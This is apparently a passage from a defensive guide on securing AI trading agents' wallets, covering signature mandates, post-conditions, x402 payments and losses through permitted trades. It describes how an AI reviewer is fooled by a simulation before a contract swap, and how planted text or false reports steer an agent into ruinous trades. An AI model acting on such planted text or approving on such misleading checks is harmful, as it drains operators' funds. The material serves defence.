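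The simulation helped the reviewer catch one kind of attack but made it more likely to miss another. The reviewer stopped one of five swaps in a fake pool without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation showed how little the pool paid. But when the attacker planned to replace a pool's code after the check, the reviewer approved two of five swaps without the simulation and all five with it. The simulation ran before the code was replaced, so its result was accurate at the time and made the pool look safe.

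With only five variants, a change from two approvals to five could be chance. But the reviewer also approved 98% of honest transactions instead of 85%, which suggests that a clean simulation made it more likely to approve transactions in general. An operator who uses a model as a reviewer should also tell it what the simulation can't show, such as whether the contract's administrators can change its code and whether the token's owner can raise its fee.

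A reviewer can still add to post-conditions by judging whether a transaction is risky, since post-conditions test only the outcome. Without the simulation, the reviewer rejected every swap that the attacker planned to sandwich, because a large trade with a minimum output of zero is reckless whether or not anyone attacks it. For the same reason, it also rejected all five such swaps that no one attacked.

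### Post-conditions in existing wallets

Phantom, a wallet company, already uses a simpler form of the idea on Solana. It adds instructions to its users' transactions to check the state of the chain and make the transaction fail if the state isn't as expected. Berger says in *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol* that the instructions confirm that the changes shown in the preview are the ones that occur. Phantom warns developers that the checks can stop a transaction that would otherwise succeed. Unlike Ghosh's guard, these instructions compare the result with the preview, not with a limit on losses, so a transaction that was harmful in the preview can still pass.

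On Ethereum, an operator currently needs a smart account with its own checking function. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such checks into the network itself. Code at the end of a transaction could read the balances, storage and contract code that the transaction had changed, and cancel its effects. This could cover assets that Ghosh's guard doesn't track, because the check could reject any unexpected change. The proposal is still a draft and depends on another proposal. Developers discussing *EIP-7906* report test implementations but still disagree about parts of the design.

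Forshtat and colleagues warn that a check is unsafe if it reads its reference price during the transaction, because earlier steps of the same transaction can move that price. The minimum amounts and permitted addresses should be fixed when the wallet signs. They also point out that no check of this kind can stop a thief from using an approval the wallet granted earlier, because the thief's own transaction doesn't include the check.

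## Does a signature grant more than the operator approved?

An agent may also sign messages that other people submit later, in transactions that don't include the wallet's post-conditions. For example, a merchant's payment service can pass a signed message to the USDC contract, which checks the signature and moves the money. The agent then needs no ether for fees. But the receiving contract's code determines what the message permits, so an operator can approve a message whose payee, amount and date all look right and still grant more than the intended payment.

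### Payments that someone else submits

x402 is a payment protocol from Coinbase, named after the web's status code for "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with the chain, token, recipient and amount. The agent returns a signed message. A facilitator, which is a service that verifies and submits payments for merchants, then sends the message to the blockchain.

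Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the buyer approved. The buyer can approve a finished checkout, or approve constraints in advance and let the agent complete a purchase within them. The constraints specify merchants and amounts in ordinary currency. The USDC contract processes only addresses and base units, and it never receives the AP2 record. Someone has to translate the constraints into a message for the wallet to sign, and the contract enforces only what that message contains.

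### The condition a signature must meet

You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, give an exact condition for when a signature stays within its mandate. They write a mandate as

M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁]),

where c is the chain, a is the token, Y is a finite set of payee addresses, κ is the maximum total and [t₀, t₁] is the time window. A sequence of transfers is within the mandate if every transfer uses that chain and token, goes to an address in Y and happens inside the window, and if the amounts add up to no more than κ.

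A wallet may sign a message or a transaction, so they use σ for either. Auth(σ) is the set of all transfer sequences out of the wallet that an adversary could cause with σ and no other signature. They call this set the authority closure. The signature respects the mandate if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧,

where ⟦M⟧ is the set of all sequences within the mandate. In words, nothing that anyone can do with the signed object may fall outside what the operator approved.

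Suppose the operator approves paying one data provider up to 25 USDC by Friday. A signature that lets the provider collect 10 USDC on Wednesday and 15 on Thursday grants no more than the operator approved. A signature that also lets the provider send the 25 USDC to some other address grants more, even if the provider would never do that.

The condition is demanding because it must hold even if the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and anyone else named in the message are all hostile. Most merchants are honest, but a thief who later steals an honest merchant's key can use every right the merchant still has.

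### A permit for 285.09 USDC

A permit is a signed message that creates a token approval. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) specifies its fields: the owner, the spender, the amount, a counter that prevents reuse, and a deadline. Anyone may submit it. The token contract rejects a permit that arrives after its deadline, but it doesn't check the deadline again when the spender uses the resulting approval.

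In one case that You and colleagues ran, the mandate allowed 285.09 USDC to go to one payee within 46.4 hours. The permit named that payee as spender for exactly that amount, with a deadline well within the 46.4 hours.

| Time after signing | Event |
|---|---|
| at once | the adversary submits the permit, and the token contract records the approval |
| 30.8 hours | the permit's deadline passes |
| 46.4 hours | the mandate ends |
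| 31.9 days | the adversary moves 285.09 USDC to an address of their own |

The permit passed a comparison of its fields with the mandate, an address allowlist, and a simulation. The simulation didn't flag it because creating an approval doesn't change any balance. The adversary used the permit to take the money 30 days after the mandate ended.

The adversary needed the payee's key to spend the approval, so the case involves a dishonest payee or a thief who has stolen that key. An honest payee would have collected the 285.09 USDC on the first day and left nothing to steal. The operator can also cancel the approval by setting it to zero, if they know it exists.

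A wallet can't determine from the fields alone how long an approval lasts. Lundfall mentions a token called Stake whose permit function takes the same arguments as the one in DAI, a well-known dollar token, but in Stake the approval itself ends on the signed date.

### What each kind of signature allows

The table follows the analysis by You and colleagues of the contracts that receive each kind of signed object.

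| Signed object | Who picks the recipient | What caps the amount | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | the signer | the signed amount, once | when it executes; it has no expiry date |
| Approval | the spender | the approved amount, or nothing if it is the maximum value | when the spender has used it up or the owner revokes it |
| Permit | the spender | the same as for an approval | the same as for an approval; the deadline limits only submission |
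| Permit2 signature transfer | the spender, unless the spender is a contract that fixes the recipient | the signed maximum, once | at the signed deadline |
| Permit2 allowance | the spender | the signed amount, or nothing if it is the maximum value | at the allowance's own expiry date |
| ERC-3009 authorisation | the signer | the signed amount, once | at the signed end time |
| Delegation | the delegate, unless a caveat fixes the recipient | an amount caveat, if there is one | at the date in a time caveat, or when the owner revokes it |

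Permit2 is Uniswap's shared approval contract. A user approves it once, usually for an unlimited amount, and afterwards applications need only signed messages. In Uniswap's *Signature Transfer*, the signed part of the message contains the token, a maximum amount, a nonce and a deadline. The spender fills in the recipient at execution, in a separate, unsigned part.

The signer can also sign extra data, called a witness, which might name the recipient. But the witness restricts the payment only if the spender contract enforces it. x402 uses a contract that pays the recipient named in the witness. You and your colleagues wrote a look-alike contract that accepts the same witness but ignores the recipient, and Permit2 let it send the money anywhere. A policy engine therefore has to check which contract is the spender and what the witness contains.

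A Permit2 allowance can be used repeatedly. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* distinguishes the deadline for submitting the signature from the time when the allowance expires. An operator who limits only the submission deadline could leave an allowance in place for years.

Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, which USDC supports, was designed for single payments and creates no approval. The signed message specifies the payee, the exact amount, start and end times, and a random nonce that the token contract accepts only once.

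Delegations are the most flexible of these objects. The owner of a smart account signs a delegation that lets another address, the delegate, make the account execute calls. Caveats, which are small contracts that can cancel a call, restrict what the delegate can do. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without caveats has "infinite and unbounded authority" to do whatever the account can do.

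A delegation for one payment needs caveats for the amount, the recipient and the time. It also has to limit the delegate to the "transfer" function. If "approve" remains available, the fixed recipient can receive an approval instead of a payment and then send the tokens to anyone. One of MetaMask's code samples limits a delegation to token transfers of 10 USDC in total over seven days but doesn't fix the recipient, so the delegate could send the money to a stranger. (The sample sets the limit to 10,000 base units, which for USDC would be 0.01 rather than 10.)

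Periodic limits can also be misleading. A delegation for 10 USDC a day allows 70 USDC over a seven-day mandate, and 80 if the mandate begins partway through a daily period, because it then overlaps eight periods.

Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, the standard for delegations, recommends that applications simulate a call to find out whether a delegation permits it. x402 also relies on simulation to verify delegations. This is a reasonable way to check whether a payment will go through, but a successful simulated payment of 25 USDC doesn't show what else the delegate could do.

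### The test on 2,130 signed objects

You et al. built Closure, a Python checker of about 230 lines. For each signed object, it works out the chain, the token, the possible recipients, the largest possible total and the time window, then compares these with the mandate. It includes a list of contracts with known behaviour and treats any other contract as one that could pay anyone. For the 285.09 USDC permit, Closure finds that the recipient can be any address and that the authority never ends, so it blocks the wallet from signing.

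The test ran 62,979 short attack programs against 2,130 generated signed objects of 13 kinds, using local copies of the contracts. Some objects were correct, while others contained faults such as a look-alike address, a wrong number of decimals, a late deadline or a missing caveat. The programs submitted messages early or late, repeated them, split amounts and chose new recipients. An object counted as violating its mandate if any program made a transfer outside the mandate. By this measure, 1,680 objects violated their mandates and 450 were sound.

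| Check before signing | Violating objects accepted |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount, token and chain match the mandate | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same, and the displayed expiry is in time | 295 of 1,680 |
| Address allowlist, with amount, token and chain | 646 of 1,680 |
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 of 1,680 |
| The same, with no approval left behind | 630 of 1,680 |
| x402 facilitator's check, honest merchant | 120 of 780 |
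| x402 facilitator's check, dishonest merchant | 690 of 780 |
| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

Closure also accepted all 450 sound objects, while the address allowlist rejected 108 of them. The facilitator's check did badly with a dishonest merchant because it compares the payment with the merchant's own requirements. If the merchant asks for too much or gives the wrong address, a payment that matches the request still passes.

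Even together, a field-and-expiry check and an address allowlist let through 265 violating objects, some more dangerous than others. Ninety were permits or Permit2 messages that let the spender redirect the money, take it after the mandate ended, or both. Thirty were pairs of authorisations for the same purchase, which an agent might sign when retrying a payment, and the payee could collect both. Another 55 exceeded the cap by a few base units, far less than a cent. The remaining 90 became valid before the mandate began, so their main fault was that they allowed payment too early.

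The loss from a wrong amount depends on what the agent signs. If the agent gets the decimals wrong and signs an exact payment a trillion times too large, the payment fails for lack of funds. The same mistake in an approval lets the spender take the whole balance.

You et al. also added Closure to x402's reference client and ran it on a local chain with a mandate to pay 25 USDC to one shop. With an ERC-3009 authorisation, the 25 USDC payment to the shop went through, but Closure refused a payment of the same amount to another payee before the wallet signed it. On the Permit2 route, Closure also refused a 26 USDC payment to the shop. The checker took at most 12 microseconds to check a typical object of each kind, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

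### A checker and attacks by the same authors

A perfect score is less impressive when the same people wrote the checker, the faulty objects and the attacks, because a mistaken belief about how a contract works could affect all three. You et al. acknowledge this and ran two further checks.

In the first, a standard testing tool generated its own sequences of actions to test 71 of the objects. It made a forbidden transfer with 49 of the 56 violating objects and with none of the 15 sound ones. Most of the seven it missed required acting at an exact second or with an exact amount, so its failure to break the sound objects is only moderate evidence that they are safe. In the second, the researchers weakened one of Closure's rules at a time. Of the 22 weakened versions, 15 made at least one wrong decision in the test, which suggests the objects were varied enough to expose many errors.

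During development, Closure and the attack software sometimes disagreed. The researchers traced every disagreement to a fault in the attack software, such as failing to spend a periodic allowance in every period. They fixed those faults and never changed Closure to match, so the final agreement is partly due to the fixes. Other researchers would have to write their own attacks to check the agreement, because the team restricts access to the attack sequences.

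The proportions don't show what happens in practice. The team generated thirty objects for each applicable combination of fault and kind, and nobody has measured how often real agents sign such objects. The main test also used a substitute for the USDC contract. Closure assumes that an ordinary transfer executes as soon as the wallet sends it, but a real one can wait for hours if its fee is too low.

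Another possible objection is that the condition is too strict. An operator who trusts the payee with 25 USDC may not care whether the payee first moves the money to its own account or sends it straight to a supplier. You et al. repeated the analysis, counting any transfer the payee chooses as a payment to the payee. Sixty of the 1,680 objects became acceptable, mostly Permit2 messages that name the payee as spender. Permits and ordinary approvals still failed because they don't expire.

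### Fixing the recipient, the total and the execution time

You et al. prove that a signature can stay within a mandate only if its fields, or the code of a trusted contract, fix the possible recipients, cap the total and limit when transfers can execute. This is the most useful result for an operator, and it doesn't depend on the test score. If the recipient is left open, the holder can choose an address outside the mandate. If the total is open, they can take more than the mandate allows, and if the time is open, they can make transfers after the mandate ends.

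An allowlist for signed messages should therefore start with the kind of message. The example agent, which only swaps and deposits, needs no signed payments, and its account can keep rejecting all messages signed with the agent key. Suppose, however, that the operator wants it to buy price data through x402, from one provider, for up to 5 USDC over 30 days. The policy engine could then allow one kind of message on these conditions:

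| Field | Condition |
|---|---|
| Kind of message | ERC-3009 authorisation |
| Token and chain | USDC on Base |
| Recipient | the provider's address, as entered by the operator |
| Amount | at most 0.05 USDC, and at most 5 USDC over all messages |
| Start time | no earlier than the start of the 30 days |
| End time | within five minutes of signing, and no later than the end of the 30 days |

The provider's address must not come from the server's payment request, because that request is outside content. The engine must also count each message toward the 5 USDC budget when the agent signs it, even if nobody has submitted it yet. If the agent signs a payment of 0.05 USDC, receives an error and signs another, the provider can collect both, so the engine must count 0.10 USDC. The engine can return a payment's amount to the budget once the signed message expires unused.

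The ERC-3009 standard is meant for ordinary accounts, and under it smart accounts should use normal token transfers instead. The operator could therefore pay for data from a separate ordinary account that holds only a few USDC. Alternatively, the smart account can make the transfer with a session key. A plain transfer from an ordinary account has no expiry date, so You and colleagues recommend that wallets refuse such transfers when the mandate has a deadline. With a session key, the key's expiry date provides the time limit.

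The strict rule would reject even the approvals that the example agent needs for Uniswap and the vault. Closure makes an exception for approvals to Permit2, because Permit2 moves tokens only with a further signature from the owner. The operator can make a similar exception for an exchange router, but only after confirming that its code takes tokens solely from the account that calls it. Uniswap warns that if a router spends any valid Permit2 message without checking the caller, an attacker can reuse a user's signature and redirect the funds. An approval to a merchant's ordinary address doesn't belong on the list.

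### What a fixed payee leaves open

An ERC-3009 authorisation fixes the payee and the amount, but in the usual version anyone who obtains the signed message can submit it. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations redeemed on Base between May and November 2026 and found that 98.7% of them were redeemable by anyone who held their signatures. Registered x402 facilitators had submitted nearly all of those the researchers could decode, and the median payment was about half a cent.

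Someone who intercepts such a message can't take the money, but they can submit it before the facilitator does, which makes the merchant's server record a failed payment, or hold it back until just before it expires. The median authorisation had 296 seconds left when someone redeemed it, but 0.6% had more than 30 days left.

They may also be able to claim the payment for their own order at the same price if the merchant checks only the payee and the amount. In 20-second samples, 40.1% of authorisations overlapped in time with another that had the same payer, payee and amount, so such a merchant couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers looked for opportunities rather than attacks, so the sample doesn't show that anyone has lost money this way.

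To tie a payment to one order, the wallet can replace the random nonce with a hash of the order's terms, which the merchant can recompute. ERC-3009 also has a second version of the message that works only if the payee submits it. A merchant with an ordinary account and a separate facilitator can't use that version directly, so the agent instead pays a small contract, which checks the facilitator and the terms and forwards the money in the same transaction. Mandatelock, a contract of this kind by You et al., rejected all 10,800 test payments with altered terms. It cost $0.0009 per payment, compared with $0.0007 for a plain x402 payment.

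However, the signed recipient is then the contract, not the merchant. When the researchers tried this in MetaMask's browser extension, the approval screen showed the contract's address and never named the merchant. A recipient allowlist can't tell merchants apart either, because the contract's address is the same for every merchant that uses it. The policy engine would have to receive the order's terms along with the message, check the merchant named in them, and recompute the hash to confirm that the agent is signing those terms.

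## How can money be lost through permitted actions?

An agent may lose its balance through permitted trades even if the operator fixes the list of payees in advance, rejects stray signatures and keeps the owner key offline. An attacker can rob an agent that can't withdraw by taking the other side of its trades. He can sell to the agent at a price far above the real one and withdraw the proceeds from his own account.

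Suppose a token normally trades at 1 USDC on an exchange that matches buyers with sellers, and few people are selling. An attacker buys up the cheap offers, leaving only his own at 3 USDC. He then uses planted text or a stolen agent key to make the agent spend 10,000 USDC on the token. The agent receives 3,333 tokens, worth about 3,333 USDC once the price falls back, and the attacker is almost 6,700 USDC richer. A ban on withdrawals wouldn't prevent this, because the agent only exchanged one asset for another.

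On Uniswap, the attacker would use a sandwich attack. Base keeps pending transactions secret, but that doesn't stop an attacker who dictates the agent's trades, because he already knows when they will happen.

### Thefts with keys that could only trade

Thieves have done this with exchange keys for years. The cases below involved no AI agent, but they are useful precedents because an exchange receives the same valid order whether a thief or a deceived agent sends it.

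Binance (2018) describes an attack that began with copies of its website, whose addresses differed from the real one by two small dots. Customers typed their passwords into the copies. The attackers used each stolen login to create a trading key, then waited. On 7 March 2018, within two minutes, they spent the victims' bitcoin on VIA, a thinly traded coin, while 31 accounts they had prepared sold VIA at the inflated price. Binance's risk system automatically halted withdrawals, so the attackers couldn't take the bitcoin out, and Binance froze the VIA they had deposited.

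Some of the victims' bitcoin went to traders uninvolved in the attack, and Binance said it could not reverse those trades, although it also announced that all funds were safe. A victim can therefore lose money even if the thief gets nothing. Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018) also mentions the trades that Binance could not undo.

In October 2022, thieves used the same method on customers of the exchange FTX. Many of them had given trading keys to 3Commas, a service that runs trading bots on its customers' exchange accounts. Blockworks' *FTX To Reimburse $6M to 3Commas Phishing Attack Victims* reports that one customer's account traded DMG, the token of a defunct lending project, more than 5,000 times on 19 October and lost nearly $1.6 million, or only about $320 per trade. Wu (2022), in *The FTX wash trading and theft incident*, reports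 that DMG's trading volume on FTX rose a thousandfold and its price moved two- to threefold, yet the unauthorised trades continued for days. Another victim lost about 104 bitcoin through a connection he had set up over a year earlier and never used for a bot.

CryptoSlate's *On-chain data reveals Binance US, Bittrex also targeted by API attack* reports an estimate by the analysis firm X-explore that the FTX thieves also took 1,053 ether from Binance US and 301 from Bittrex, again through thinly traded coins.

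3Commas initially blamed phishing and malware. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) reports that an anonymous user published 100,000 API keys in December and that the company's chief executive confirmed they came from its service. By then, a group of traders had reported losses of about $22 million. 3Commas' *Notice on API data disclosure incident* acknowledges the earlier explanation but doesn't establish how the October thieves got their keys. Some of the October victims said they had never used 3Commas.

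FTX paid its customers $6 million and said it would never do so again. Binance refused to reimburse users who complained in December. According to BeInCrypto, Binance's chief executive argued that the exchange could not rule out that users had stolen from themselves, because the trades used keys the users had created. An operator whose own agent placed the orders would probably have an even weaker claim to reimbursement.

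### A pool that turned trading rights into a withdrawal

A trading key may also allow actions that aren't trades. Lighter is an exchange for perpetual futures. Its documentation, *API keys*, stated in October 2026 that a key could trade, change leverage and move money between accounts with the same owner. Sending money to anyone else also required a signature from the account owner's wallet.

A month later, a thief got around this rule. The Block's *Lighter reopens withdrawals after trader's API key leak* (2026) explains that he used a trader's key to open a public pool, a fund in which anyone can buy shares, and bought shares from his own account. He then moved the trader's money into the pool without creating new shares. This made the existing shares more valuable, and he redeemed his. Lighter apparently treated the pool as another account of the same owner.

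Suppose the thief holds 100 of a pool's 101 shares, each worth 1 USDC, and moves 10,000 USDC from the victim's account into the pool. The pool is now worth 10,101 USDC, and his shares entitle him to 10,001.

Lighter's emergency pause on withdrawals allowed it to return about $5 million. It didn't disclose the total, which outside analysts estimated at $15.5 million. A transfer to a public pool now needs the wallet's signature, and Lighter is adding limits on which markets each key can trade. The case is another reason to test whether an agent key on Hyperliquid can deposit into a vault.

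### Losses at a fair price

An attacker can also cause losses even when every trade executes at the market price. A planted report that a large exchange is about to list a small token might persuade the agent to buy it. If the attacker bought first, he can sell to the agents that believe the report. Comparing the agent's order with the current market price would reveal nothing wrong. The trick is less profitable with ether, because a few deceived agents can't move its price much, but the operator still pays the fees and bears the risk of an unwanted position.

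Leverage can do more damage. It lets a trader hold a position larger than the deposit, or margin, that backs it. ATA Network's *Update Position Leverage*, a guide to a third-party trading interface, gives Hyperliquid's maximum as 25 times for ether. With 10,000 USDC of margin, the agent could hold 250,000 USDC worth of ether, and a 4% price fall would wipe out the margin. The exchange would normally close the position somewhat earlier. The attacker needs no skill to cause this loss, because ether often moves that much in a day.

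A leverage setting doesn't limit an agent whose key can change it, and Chainstack says agent keys can do so on Hyperliquid. MetaMask offers agents a command to change a position's leverage, and scripts can skip the confirmation for its trading commands. Nansen's *Prepare a leverage update* says that with "cross" margin, the account's entire margin backs each position. "Isolated" margin puts at risk only what the trader committed to that position, but an agent that can choose between the two can choose cross margin and put the whole account's margin at risk.

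Needless trading also costs money. If the example agent made 100 swaps, trading its whole balance back and forth in a pool with a 0.3% fee, it would lose about 2,600 USDC in fees alone. The fees go to whoever supplied the pool's money, so an attacker who supplied half the money would collect half the fees. Leverage also multiplies fees, because exchanges charge them on the full position. At 0.05% per trade, opening and closing the 250,000 USDC position would cost 250 USDC.

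### Thirty trades at a 1.8% loss

Small losses can pass a check on each trade and still add up, as in the slow drain that *Proof-Gated Signing* only partly contained. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 USDC wallet allows each trade to lose up to 3% but sets no limit on volume. An attacker gets the agent to trade the whole balance repeatedly at a price 1.8% worse than the fair one. After n trades, the loss in USDC is

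10,000 × (1 − 0.982ⁿ).

| Trades | Balance left (USDC) | Total lost (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,820 | 180 |
| 2 | 9,643 | 357 |
| 3 | 9,470 | 530 |
| 10 | 8,339 | 1,661 |
| 20 | 6,954 | 3,046 |
| 30 | 5,799 | 4,201 |

A cumulative loss limit of 500 USDC stops this at the third trade. If the policy engine calculates an order's worst possible result before signing it, it refuses that trade and the operator loses 357 USDC. If it only adds up losses afterwards, the operator loses 530 USDC.

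The earlier policy's limits of 1,000 USDC per transaction and 3,000 per day would also limit the loss. At a loss rate of 1.8%, the agent could lose at most 54 USDC a day, but the total could still reach 1,620 USDC over a 30-day mandate.

### Trading only in liquid markets

In the 2018 and 2022 thefts, the attackers chose thinly traded coins because moving their prices was cheap. Prices are also cheaper to move in small pools. Suppose an agent is about to swap 1,000 USDC in a pool that holds 100,000 USDC and the same value of ether. To worsen the agent's price by 1.8%, an attacker has to trade about 900 USDC first. The attacker gains about 18 USDC and pays about 5 in fees. In a pool 100 times larger, the attacker gains the same 18 USDC but has to trade about 90,000 and pay over 500 in fees, so the attack loses money.

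This restriction doesn't hinder the example agent, which trades only USDC and ether, provided that the operator picks a large pool. It would rule out most of the work of an agent that looks for opportunities in small tokens. The operator should also not select markets by recent volume alone. During the Bittrex attack, the coin pair that the thieves probably used had the second-highest volume on the exchange, possibly because of the attack itself. The amount on offer near the current price, measured over several weeks, is a better guide.

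### Bounding the price

A policy engine can compare each order with a price from a source that neither the agent nor the market being traded can influence. Limiting deviation from that price to 1% would have blocked purchases of DMG at two or three times its normal price. But for a small token, the supposedly independent source may take its price from the market the attacker is manipulating.

Some exchanges set their own price limits. OnFinality, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure, says Hyperliquid rejects orders priced too far from its reference price. Exchanges set these limits to prevent absurd trades, so they may be much wider than an individual operator would choose.

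A tight price bound makes honest orders fail when the market moves faster than the price source. In the session test of *Proof-Gated Signing*, the number of honest transactions that passed fell from 183 to 155 of 200 when pool prices drifted away from the feed. A tight bound also doesn't prevent repeated losses. Thirty trades of the whole balance, each at a 1% loss, would still cost about 2,600 USDC.

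### Capping leverage

With leverage of 25, a single trade at a price 1.8% worse than the fair one costs 4,500 USDC, which is more than all thirty trades together cost without leverage. Hyperliquid sets leverage separately for each asset, and an agent could open positions in several, so the cap should apply to the total value of the agent's positions compared with its balance.

The agent must also be unable to change the cap. Kraken's *Clear the off-book max leverage cap* describes a cap that only the master account can remove, but it applies only to trades arranged outside the public order book. On an exchange with no such setting, the policy engine has to check each order's size against existing positions.

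The example agent doesn't need leverage, so its operator can forbid leverage entirely. An agent that profits from tiny price differences between two markets may need leverage to be worthwhile, and a 2x cap could remove most of its profit. Even at 2x leverage, a 50% fall in price would wipe out the margin.

### Limiting how often the agent trades

The theft of $1.6 million in more than 5,000 trades suggests limiting the number of trades an agent can make each day. At ten trades a day of the same average size, the thief would have taken only about $3,200 daily. But he would presumably have placed larger orders, so the size of trades needs a limit too. Limiting the number helps mainly by slowing the loss. At three trades a day, the thirty-trade drain takes ten days, and a person who checks the account daily has a good chance of noticing.

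A daily limit on the number of trades doesn't hinder an agent that rebalances once a week, but it is unworkable for one that constantly posts buy and sell offers. An attacker could use up the day's trades and leave the agent unable to sell in a falling market. The operator can exempt cancellations and orders that only reduce an existing position.

### Budgets for cumulative losses

A loss budget catches many small losses that each look acceptable, but ordinary costs use it up too. At a 0.3% fee, each legitimate swap of 1,000 USDC costs 3 USDC. Three swaps a day for 30 days would use 270 USDC of a 500 USDC budget. With a 200 USDC budget, an agent making only these swaps would have to stop on day 23.

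*Proof-Gated Signing* suggests scaling the budget with trading volume. That makes sense if the operator estimates the volume in advance. If the budget instead grows with each actual trade, an attacker can enlarge it by making the agent trade more.

How often a budget resets matters as much as its size. Suppose the 500 USDC budget resets every midnight. The attacker could make two trades on each of the first two days, then three or four a day as the balance shrinks. He would finish the thirty trades on the tenth day, and the operator would lose the same 4,200 USDC as with no budget. The daily budget limits losses to 500 USDC a day, but over 30 days it would permit 15,000 USDC, more than the wallet contains. A budget that resets each session is even weaker if the attacker can crash the agent or start a new session. To limit the total loss, the operator needs a counter that runs for the whole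 mandate, survives restarts, and resets only with the owner's approval.

A loss budget that only compares what each trade gave with what it received will include losses from bad prices and fees, but not from a leveraged position that the agent opens at a fair price and that later collapses. To limit those losses too, the operator has to track the value of the whole account and stop new trades when it has fallen by, say, 10%. This limit will sometimes stop an honest agent merely because the price of ether fell.

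### Keeping the balance small

The only limit in TON's agent wallets is the balance. Keeping it small also caps losses from bad trades, fees and leverage. On an exchange, this requires giving the agent its own account or sub-account, with a key that can't access the rest of the money. Kraken lets customers issue independent keys for each sub-account.

Limiting the agent's balance also limits profit. A strategy that earns 5% a year makes 500 USDC on the full 10,000 but only 50 on a balance of 1,000, and fixed transaction fees take a larger share of the smaller profit. Some strategies also need enough money on hand to act when an opportunity appears.

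Automatic refills defeat this limit, just as a daily reset defeats a loss budget. The operator should find out where the money went before approving a refill.
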